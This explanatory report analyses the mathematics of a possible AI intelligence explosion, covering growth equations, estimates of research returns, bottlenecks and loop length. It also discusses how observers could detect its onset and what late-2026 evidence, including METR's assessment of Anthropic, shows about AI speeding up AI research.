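Let A stand for how good AI is, on some scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a simple equation for how A changes over time:

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p sets how much the current level of AI contributes to the next improvement. Ord calls this exponent r, but this report uses p because other researchers use r for a different quantity.

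Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

| Exponent p | Growth of A | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | Takes twice as long |
| ½ | Quadratic | Takes about 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | Takes the same time |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Takes half as long |

Doublings that keep getting shorter by the same factor fit into a finite time, even if there are infinitely many of them. The thought experiment that Chalmers discussed, in which computers reach infinite speed after four years, is the case p = 2. For any p above 1, A reaches infinity at the time

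t* = 1 / ((p − 1) k A₀^(p−1))

where A₀ is the starting level. This is a mathematical singularity. An exponent of 1.01 leads there too, only much later.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recount in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* how the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones re-examined Good's argument using a one-parameter equation of this kind. In these terms, Good took for granted that p is above 1.

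Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola would still be a good model of AI progress if it fitted while A rose by several orders of magnitude, even if it stopped fitting well before t*, when the hyperbola becomes infinite. Similarly, people use exponential growth to describe the early spread of a disease, although that growth eventually stops.

### Where the exponent comes from

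To find out whether p is above 1, researchers build it up from an account of how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed one in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The other two parameters describe what holds research back:

- λ (lambda) covers duplicated effort. If λ is ½, a team four times as large makes progress only twice as fast, because its members get in each other's way or discover the same things.
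- β (beta) covers ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, then every time A doubles, the percentage growth that a team of fixed size can achieve falls by half.

With a fixed number of researchers, p equals 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by pointing out that the number of people had also grown exponentially.

AI changes the picture because software can supply the researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, or compute. The amount of AI labour is then compute times efficiency, L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

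dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays constant, p is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, meaning each improvement adds more to the research effort than to the difficulty of the next improvement.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same equation. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They divide λ by β, whereas Ord subtracts, and call the result the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Fully automated AI research speeds up if r is above 1, continues at a steady pace if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

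So the literature contains two quantities called r. They are related by

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

and they pass 1 together, so they always agree on whether progress speeds up. They can disagree widely on how quickly. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.4, p is 1.2, and each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last. If λ is 2.8 and β is 2, r is still 1.4, but p is 1.8 and each doubling takes only 57 percent as long.

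Researchers can estimate the ratio from history much more easily than they can separate λ from β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when technology grows at a steady rate, that rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If the number of researchers rises by 10 percent a year and software improves by 14 percent a year, r is 1.4.

Ord cautions that this is an efficiency explosion, with more and more copies of the same AI, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. That is reasonable if AI can already do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case where only humans can do some of the tasks, and extra copies don't help with those. In that model, research capacity grows only as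 fast as the slower of two processes, the growth of effective compute and the shrinking of the share of human-only tasks, so efficiency alone can't produce an explosion.

### What the estimates imply

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 percent credible intervals are much wider: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values at which AI progress would fade.

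To see how fast an explosion might be, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The surplus λ − β is 0.39, so p is 1.39. By coincidence r is also 1.39, because β is so close to 1, and this makes the two quantities easy to confuse. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. At today's pace, software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Let the first doubling after full automation take that long.
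2. Each later doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76 percent, of the time of the one before.
3. The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, when software is some 370 times as good as at the start.
4. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

About a year and a half after full automation, then, AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in five weeks, provided that r stays the same and nothing else slows progress. That would be an intelligence explosion in the sense that years of advances would fit into months. The calculation may even underestimate the starting pace, because step 1 leaves out any jump in pace when AI takes over from human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands.

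The λ value of 1.40 is somewhat suspect, however, because in Ord's account duplicated effort keeps λ at or below 1. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. The figure is probably high because compute grew alongside the research workforce, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would bias r upward.

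The effect of an error depends on which number is wrong. If r is 1.39 but λ is only 1, β must be 0.72. The surplus then falls to 0.28, and the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. But if the true value of r is below 1, there is no explosion.

Other errors could go either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who publish in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Most estimates, by contrast, leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools and further fine-tuning, and including them could raise r. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in this debate as "shakier than most people realize". The estimates make an explosion a serious possibility, but I don't think they make it the expected outcome of automation.

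### A date that is not a forecast

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out when the same equation reaches infinity. They convert a doubling time of 4.5 months into a growth rate of ln 2 / 4.5, or 0.154 a month. With a surplus of 0.39, the date is

1 / (0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months

after the start. This seems to contradict Chan and colleagues, whose pace is merely ten times faster after 17 months. The difference comes from what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. A rate of 0.154 a month would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant, but it rises from the first day, so the first doubling actually takes 3.94 months. If the first doubling really takes 4.5 months, infinity moves to 19 months.

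The two results are then consistent. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so the pace reaches ten times the original when a tenth of the time remains, which is 17.1 months into the 19. It would reach a hundred times the original less than six days before the end.

Li and colleagues present these dates as illustrations of their theorems, not forecasts, and give several reasons for this. Their model puts no limits on compute or data, and it requires a value for the size of a typical improvement, which nobody has measured. When improvements arrive at random times, the simulated dates vary, and larger improvements widen the range. If each improvement makes AI 1 percent better, 90 percent of the dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one makes AI twice as good, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

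Uncertainty about r spreads the dates further. Li and colleagues tried a range of values that matches the first of the three credible intervals and found about a one-in-four chance of no explosion. When one did happen, the median wait was 17.3 months, but 15 percent of cases took more than five years. The average wait was infinite, because an explosion can take almost any length of time when r is only just above 1.

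This model also counts time only from when AI does all the research, which hasn't happened yet. The 1960 population model that Thorstad discussed is a reason to be cautious about dates of this kind, because it predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

### What could slow the loop

The equation includes only one of the frictions that Chan and colleagues list, diminishing returns. It leaves out shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that simply take time.

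**Compute.** Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a flood of AI researchers might end up queuing for the same chips. How badly this would slow them depends on how far clever thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with the formula

output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is compute, L is research labour, and both equal 1 at the start. The equal weights of ½ are for simplicity. When ρ (rho) is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays fixed. A thousandfold increase in labour then raises output about tenfold. With unlimited labour the second term vanishes, and output stops at (½)^(−5), or 32 times its original level. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about 30 for the same ρ.

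A ceiling of this kind rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows an intelligence explosion, because at 30 times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take twelve days. If ρ were −1, the ceiling would be only double today's pace, which is too slow to count as an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how replaceable compute is by fitting two versions of such a formula to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they have already predicted the behaviour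 of large models from very small ones.

**Data.** Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress past 2028. Human experts may also have little to teach a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers work around these limits by training models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. It suits biology less because experiments there are slow and expensive. During an intelligence explosion, AI could therefore advance rapidly in some fields and make little progress in others.

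**Tasks that resist automation.** If 5 percent of the work has to be done at human speed, the whole can go at most 20 times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless calculate that automating just 13 percent of tasks in every sector of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. Their model includes feedback loops besides the software loop, because AI also improves chips and raises economic output, which pays for more chips. In the model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

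The 13 percent figure assumes that enough AI output can make up for any shortage of work that only people can do, which removes the bottleneck in the 5 percent example. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that bottlenecks matter in reality. They also show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset the drag from bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues find no data on how fast that would have to be or which tasks will be automated last. Davidson and colleagues add that even above the threshold, output could take many decades to reach infinity.

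A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, which could slow an intelligence explosion. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. More efficient algorithms also shorten training runs, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* suggests that runs could keep getting shorter as AI improves. Chan and colleagues don't know how much time either method can save.

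### Why the length of the loop matters

Jones's equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps with the next one. In reality, a person or system first has to design the better AI, train it and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

Suppose every loop takes three months. Ten years then contain forty loops, each of which adds a finite amount, so A is finite after ten years, however large the gains. The same holds for any other date. Even an equation that would give hyperbolic growth in continuous time, such as one with p = 2, instead produces doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

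Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous equation in which improved software joins the research effort only after a fixed delay. Even a very short delay prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time, no matter how high r is. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is still far faster than exponential.

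Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. The continuous equation with exponent p doesn't allow this, because growth is exponential at p = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time at any higher value. Ord found that other continuous equations, such as dA/dt = A log A, allow it in a narrow range of cases. Once he takes the length of the loop into account, he considers this kind of growth the normal case.

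For AI capability to become infinite by a finite date, the gains from successive generations must add up without limit, and the times the generations take must add up to a finite total. If generations take 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, the total is two years. If they take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, the times also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have happened, however large the gain from each.

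Modest gains are enough if the loops get shorter quickly. Suppose each loop makes AI 10 percent better, the first takes six months, and each takes 10 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many loops would then take 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so AI would become infinitely good after five years. If no loop can take less than a month, however, the loops reach that floor at about the eighteenth, and from then on AI improves by 10 percent a month.

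| Loops completed | AI compared with the start | Months taken, no floor | Months taken, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 times as good | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| 18 | 5.6 times as good | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| 50 | 117 times as good | 59.7 | 83.0 |
| 100 | About 13,800 times as good | 59.998 | 133.0 |

At month 60, AI without the floor has become infinitely good, while AI with the floor is about 13 times as good as at the start. Without the floor, the hundredth loop has to take less than eight minutes, including the design, training and testing of a new system.

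Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on how short these loops can get. Some are already short. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, for example. But that software is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

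A real laboratory has many overlapping loops and starts new ones before earlier ones finish. If each loop takes some minimum time, there can still be only finitely many rounds of improvement on improvement before any given date. Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover systems that have an instantaneous channel of feedback as well as the delayed one, which would matter if some useful feedback really were instantaneous.

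None of this means an intelligence explosion would be safe or slow. Ord points out that even if AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord assumes that each loop improves AI by a constant factor. If generation time has a minimum and intelligence has a maximum, he expects an explosion to go through four phases.

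In phase 0, humans do the research and AI improves exponentially at human speed. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiplications, progress looks like a straight line. New models arrive about as often as before, with gains of about the same size, and outsiders who extend the line to predict future progress tend to be right.

In phase 1, AI takes over more and more of the work, generation time falls towards machine speed, and progress rises above its earlier trend. Forecasts that extend the earlier trend turn out too low, and so do the revised forecasts. The public would see new models sooner, or with larger jumps between them, but might see this late because companies use their new systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues point out. How early anyone could distinguish this acceleration from an unusually good year is a separate problem.

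In phase 2, generation time has reached its floor, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate. In the example with the one-month floor, AI improved by 21 percent a year at first and now more than triples every year. The line on the chart is straight again but steeper. Someone who started watching at this point might report steady progress and no explosion, even though AI was improving faster than ever.

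In phase 3, the gains from each loop shrink and the curve flattens into a plateau. The cause could be a limit on intelligence itself, but Ord lists other limits that AI might reach earlier, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a lack of training data on some subjects. The height of the plateau depends on which limit AI reaches first. To an outside observer, each new model would look much like the one before it, whether AI had levelled off a little above human ability or far beyond it.

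## Could anyone tell from the inside that it had begun?

Nick Bostrom and Anil Seth have suggested that people could live through the start of a singularity without recognising it. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Week, Bostrom compares it to gliding over a black hole's event horizon, after which "everything still seems the same as before".

If life feels normal on both sides of the horizon, then the fact that it feels normal now is no evidence of whether AI has crossed it. A traveller who knew the black hole's mass and their distance from it could work out roughly when they would cross. But that calculation has a gap, because a black hole grows when more matter falls in, so the true position of the horizon depends on the future. A traveller who seems to be safely outside may already be unable to escape. The mathematics of AI progress has a similar gap.

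Seth told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". Feeling that we have reached a critical point is therefore very bad evidence that we have, because people on a steady exponential would have felt the same ten years earlier.

Seth's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion that we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. The illusion disappears on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line and faster growth bends upward. People could measure that bend while it was happening.

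Hindsight may also help less than he expects. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break, with Altman's, in which daily life still seems normal and each new AI capability could be taken as another sign that the change has arrived. Marcus doubts that there will be a "single magic moment" that our descendants think of as the singularity. Historians could have complete records of a gradual change and still disagree about when it began.

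### What past progress can't establish

Ord defines an explosion as growth towards a mathematical singularity. He shows that even good measurements of AI's progress so far cannot confirm or rule one out unless we also assume what form the growth curve takes.

Let f(A) be the speed at which AI improves when it has reached level A. The time that each small gain takes is the size of the gain divided by the speed. Adding up these times gives the date at which AI becomes infinitely good:

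t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

There is a singularity if and only if the total is finite. But the total includes every level AI would have to pass through, even those nobody has seen yet, and a very slow stretch can offset a fast one, or the reverse.

Two invented examples show how badly even a perfect record can mislead observers. In both, AI starts at A = 1, time is measured in years, and observers have seen everything up to A = 1,000.

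- In one, f(A) is A² up to 1,000 and 1,000A from then on. AI seems to be on a hyperbola that will reach infinity after one year. It reaches 1,000 just before that, then settles into exponential growth and never becomes infinite.
- In the other, f(A) is A up to 1,000 and A²/1,000 from then on. AI grows at a constant exponential rate for 6.9 years, with no hint of acceleration, and reaches infinity one year later.

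Real curves may not change form so abruptly, and Ord still counts measurements as evidence. He sees some reason to expect a singularity if a 1 percent improvement in AI raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 percent, and some reason not to if it raises the speed by less. He would also look at whether this figure is rising or falling, and at how far and how fast developers can shorten the loop from one AI system to the next. Near the borderline, however, tiny differences determine the long-run outcome, and measurements of AI are rough and noisy. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals for r include values on both sides of the borderline.

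Even a clear acceleration doesn't show that it has begun. If AI improves by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it is growing faster than exponentially. Ord points out that this pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity.

His result is weaker against more modest claims. An intelligence explosion requires only that years of advances fit into months, and people can check that from a finite record. In the first invented example, AI improves a thousandfold within a year, which would be an explosion by any reasonable standard even though no singularity follows. But people can't tell from a finite record whether the acceleration will continue.

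### Infinite scores without infinite intelligence

The answer can also depend on what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating scale. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of beating a given opponent, so measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so two people could agree on every game result and disagree about whether progress is speeding up. A singularity should be easier to agree on, because if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm.

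Chan and colleagues have a related difficulty with their own model, because they don't know how to weigh two kinds of gains that its A should include. Efficiency gains let AI do the same work with less computing power, and capability gains let it do work that no earlier system could.

Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening to AI. Physicists distinguish a coordinate singularity, which comes from the way they measure something, from an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates removes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that his coordinates had produced it, and that only the singularity at the centre was essential.

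Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. A system that fails once every 100 hours scores 100 hours, and one that never fails scores infinity. The system that never fails scores 100 percent on a scale of reliability, so the same system produces a singularity in the first measure but not in the second.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes time horizons for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It is somewhat like a mean time between failures. If we assume for simplicity that a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, its horizon determines how often it completes a one-hour task.

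| 50 percent time horizon | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 10 hours | 93.3% |
| 100 hours | 99.3% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.93% |
| Infinite | 100% |

For one-hour tasks, the first tenfold increase in the horizon adds 43 percentage points to the chance of success, and the third adds less than one. The later increases matter far more for a 1,000-hour project, where they raise the chance of success from about 0.1 percent to 50 percent. So the horizon is a useful measure, but intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to it.

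A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable, for any length of time, on the kinds of computer work that METR tests. Ord notes that it might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or being creative. Another system might do much harder work with much less computing power. He also thinks a growing horizon is unlikely to shorten the loop in which AI improves AI, because a horizon measures duration rather than speed. The measurement stops working long before infinity because METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours.

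### How long an ideal observer would need

Li and colleagues assume a form for the curve, as Ord says one must, and work out how soon someone could detect acceleration. In their test, AI progress consists of separate improvements, each of which makes AI better by the same percentage. The waiting times between them are random. An ideal observer sees every improvement as it arrives and has to choose between two hypotheses:

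- **Steady progress:** improvements keep arriving at the original average rate.
- **Acceleration:** each improvement raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage, starting with the first.

The observer knows the original rate, and also knows how large the increases would be if there were any. They decide once, after n improvements. Li and colleagues calculate the smallest n for which the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a real acceleration are both at most α. When the increases are small, it is approximately

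n = (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, so z is 1.645 if α is 5 percent. Each improvement adds ℓ = (λ − β) × ln(1 + h) to the natural logarithm of the arrival rate, where h is the size of the improvement and λ − β is the surplus from the growth model.

The formula follows from how evidence builds up:

1. After k improvements, the two hypotheses differ by kℓ in the logarithm of the arrival rate.
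2. The evidence from one waiting time grows with the square of that difference. Over n waiting times, the total is about ℓ²(1² + 2² + … + n²), or roughly ℓ²n³/3.
3. To keep both error rates at α, the total has to reach 4z².
4. Setting ℓ²n³/3 equal to 4z² and solving for n gives the formula.

With Chan and colleagues' surplus of 0.39 and improvements of 10 percent, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 1.1, or 0.0372, and n is about 29. The formula is approximate, and the exact minimum is 30. On average, the thirtieth improvement arrives 11.4 months into a run that reaches infinity after 17 months. With improvements of 1 percent, the formula gives 129 and the exact minimum is 130, but these smaller improvements arrive much more often, so the observer can decide after about 6.6 months.

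| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Pace by then, compared with the start | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | About 90 times | About 8 days |

How early anyone could tell therefore depends heavily on the size of a typical improvement, which nobody has measured. An observer who sees everything would get a useful warning if progress consists of many small steps, but if it consists of a few big jumps, even that observer couldn't be sure until AI was advancing many times faster than before.

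An observer who correctly concludes that AI is accelerating still can't say precisely when the model reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles AI's quality, the 90 percent range for the wait is 9.7 to 31.9 months at the start. Later, when the next doubling is due in one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. In both ranges, the longest wait is about 3.3 times the shortest. Something similar to Seth's point therefore holds on this much steeper curve, where every position looks the same if one measures time by the length of the current doubling.

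Real observers are much worse off than the ideal one. They don't know the original rate exactly, and Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that this alone would require about 1.59 times as many improvements. With 10 percent improvements, the decision would then come about 14 months into the 17 months. Someone who knows only that ℓ is above zero can't choose in advance an n that is sure to be enough, because the acceleration could be too weak for that many improvements to reveal. The test also assumes that acceleration starts when the record does. People who watch for years and test after every improvement will raise more false alarms unless they demand stronger evidence each time.

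Observers also have to decide what counts as an improvement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. Three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error. An observer counting new ideas could reasonably start from 722, 719 or 372, and would still have to find out which ideas helped anyone build better AI.

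### Signs of onset

These limits apply to someone who has only a record of arrival times. People who can see how the research is done have more evidence. Bostrom, despite his black-hole comparison, sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in today's AI. But he says these systems can't learn continually, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He is checking whether a part of the self-improvement loop is missing, which doesn't require a long record of progress. This check would miss an explosion that didn't need the missing part, for example because developers retrained their models so often that continual learning made little difference.

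In 1993 Vinge listed signs that the public could see, such as technological unemployment, but these would not reveal an intelligence explosion inside a company whose AI had not yet spread to the rest of the economy. He also imagined the decisive system surprising its creators, who would protest that "all our previous models were catatonic". If that is how it happens, a series of unimpressive systems would not show that the decisive one was far off.

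Chan and colleagues propose two indicators that are more direct. One is how much of AI research AI has taken over, such as the fraction of research contributions it produces. This measures how far the loop has closed, but not whether closing it speeds anything up. Even if AI did all the research, progress would still fade if r were below 1. The fraction also can't rise above 100 percent, so it couldn't show any change after full automation, which is when their calculation of a tenfold speed-up begins. It also depends on what people count, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code while researchers still chose nearly all of its experiments.

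The other indicator is the pace of progress, for example how quickly algorithms become more efficient. This is closer to the definition of an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't reveal the cause, since progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips or makes one lucky discovery. The effect of computing power is especially hard to separate out because some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only on big computers. A measure of efficiency would also miss AI that became more capable without needing less computing power to train or run. It also provides few data points, since an efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months doubles fewer than three times a year.

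Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. This excludes short spurts and speed-ups that come from hiring or new chips, but it also makes it harder to tell when the threshold has been crossed. The company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe, and then wait to see whether the speed-up lasts. Under Chan and colleagues' estimates, the smooth growth curve reaches infinity after 19 months, and the pace has doubled after 9.5. If the company waits six more months to be sure, progress will be more than five times as fast as at the start, with 3.5 months left before the curve reaches infinity. The threshold could also produce a false alarm, because a pace that doubled and then held steady would meet it without accelerating any further.

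A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero, so Ord would like companies to report how long each generation takes, especially for pretraining and for the later training on problems with checkable answers. But these reports wouldn't reveal an explosion short of a singularity if each generation brought larger gains but took as long as the last. Shorter generations could also be misleading if each brought proportionately smaller gains.

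Most of this information exists only inside the companies. To estimate r properly, Chan and colleagues would also need to know how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers. Outsiders who have only public models and papers would miss whatever had happened since the last release. Insiders would see it sooner, but they too would need an exact standard for when an explosion had begun, which Chan and colleagues leave to future work.

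## What does the evidence up to late 2026 show?

Until November 2026, most figures on how much AI helps to build AI came from the companies that build it. That month METR published an outside estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after spending eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it covers only one company, and others can't check most of it.

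### How much of the research AI does

By Anthropic's own count, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code it approved in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Neither number measures progress, since a program can be longer than it needs to be. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic because people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it.

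Anthropic's second measure is the share of its AI research and development (R&D) that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. It rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cited these figures in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November, according to Inc. Russia. More than 90 percent of the company's research now involves AI substantially, but Anthropic has not recorded AI developing a new model entirely by itself. The index also counts work without showing how much each piece matters, so that 26 percent could include very few of the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

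Li and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's measurements, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August. According to AISI's letter, which may use a different measure, each researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from half a day at the start of the year. An agent can run all night and produce nothing useful, so spending is somewhat better evidence of useful work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A company wouldn't commit that much computing power unless it expected a return. But OpenAI's own costs may be well below its prices, and its expectation could be wrong.

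In September OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Chan and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, AI systems now routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

All these numbers are self-reported, and the companies chose what to count. They agree well enough to show that AI now does a large part of the work, but they can't show that the work goes faster as a result.

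### Whether progress has sped up

To measure pace, researchers need a scale that covers many models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. In late September the science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that AI progress showed no sign of acceleration yet. Less than six weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

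Both may have described their data correctly, because METR saw scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Those scores make it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate was otherwise unchanged, though TheZvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from public models alone. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, is a speed-up by a factor of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

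METR is confident that a faster supply of chips isn't the explanation, because Anthropic's training compute did not grow any faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, in a passage that Noahpinion quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

That guess affects whether Anthropic's own threshold, a sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI, has been met. As of September, the company had found no such doubling. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, then AI alone multiplied the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, just short of doubling it. At the ends of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4. These are averages over a year in which AI's contribution was growing, so the figure for October 2026 could be higher.

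People at METR lean towards thinking that Anthropic has crossed one or more of its thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already passed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". The published numbers fit her view, but they also fit a speed-up slightly too small to reach that point.

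Readers can't conclude much more than that, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the people who saw it were very uncertain how to interpret it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying they keep competitors from learning how to speed up too. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The scores also come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A review by an independent group with deep access is still far better than a company's word, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

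METR's time horizons can't show whether superintelligent AI has arrived, because Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the 16-hour limit of the tasks, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports. AI systems saturated CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce published research, sooner. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached saturation fifteen months later.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

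Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had given about half that figure. METR gathered these answers from informal polls and interviews, which are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research showing that people judge such gains poorly.

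A twelvefold gain in productivity can be consistent with a doubling of pace, because research also needs computers for experiments, and AI doesn't make those twelve times as plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its budget efficiently, each input's share of the cost equals its influence on output. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that share stays constant, a twelvefold gain in researchers' productivity multiplies research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. The match with METR's estimate is partly luck, since neither the poll nor the cost share is precise, but the calculation shows that the twelvefold gain and the doubling could both be roughly right.

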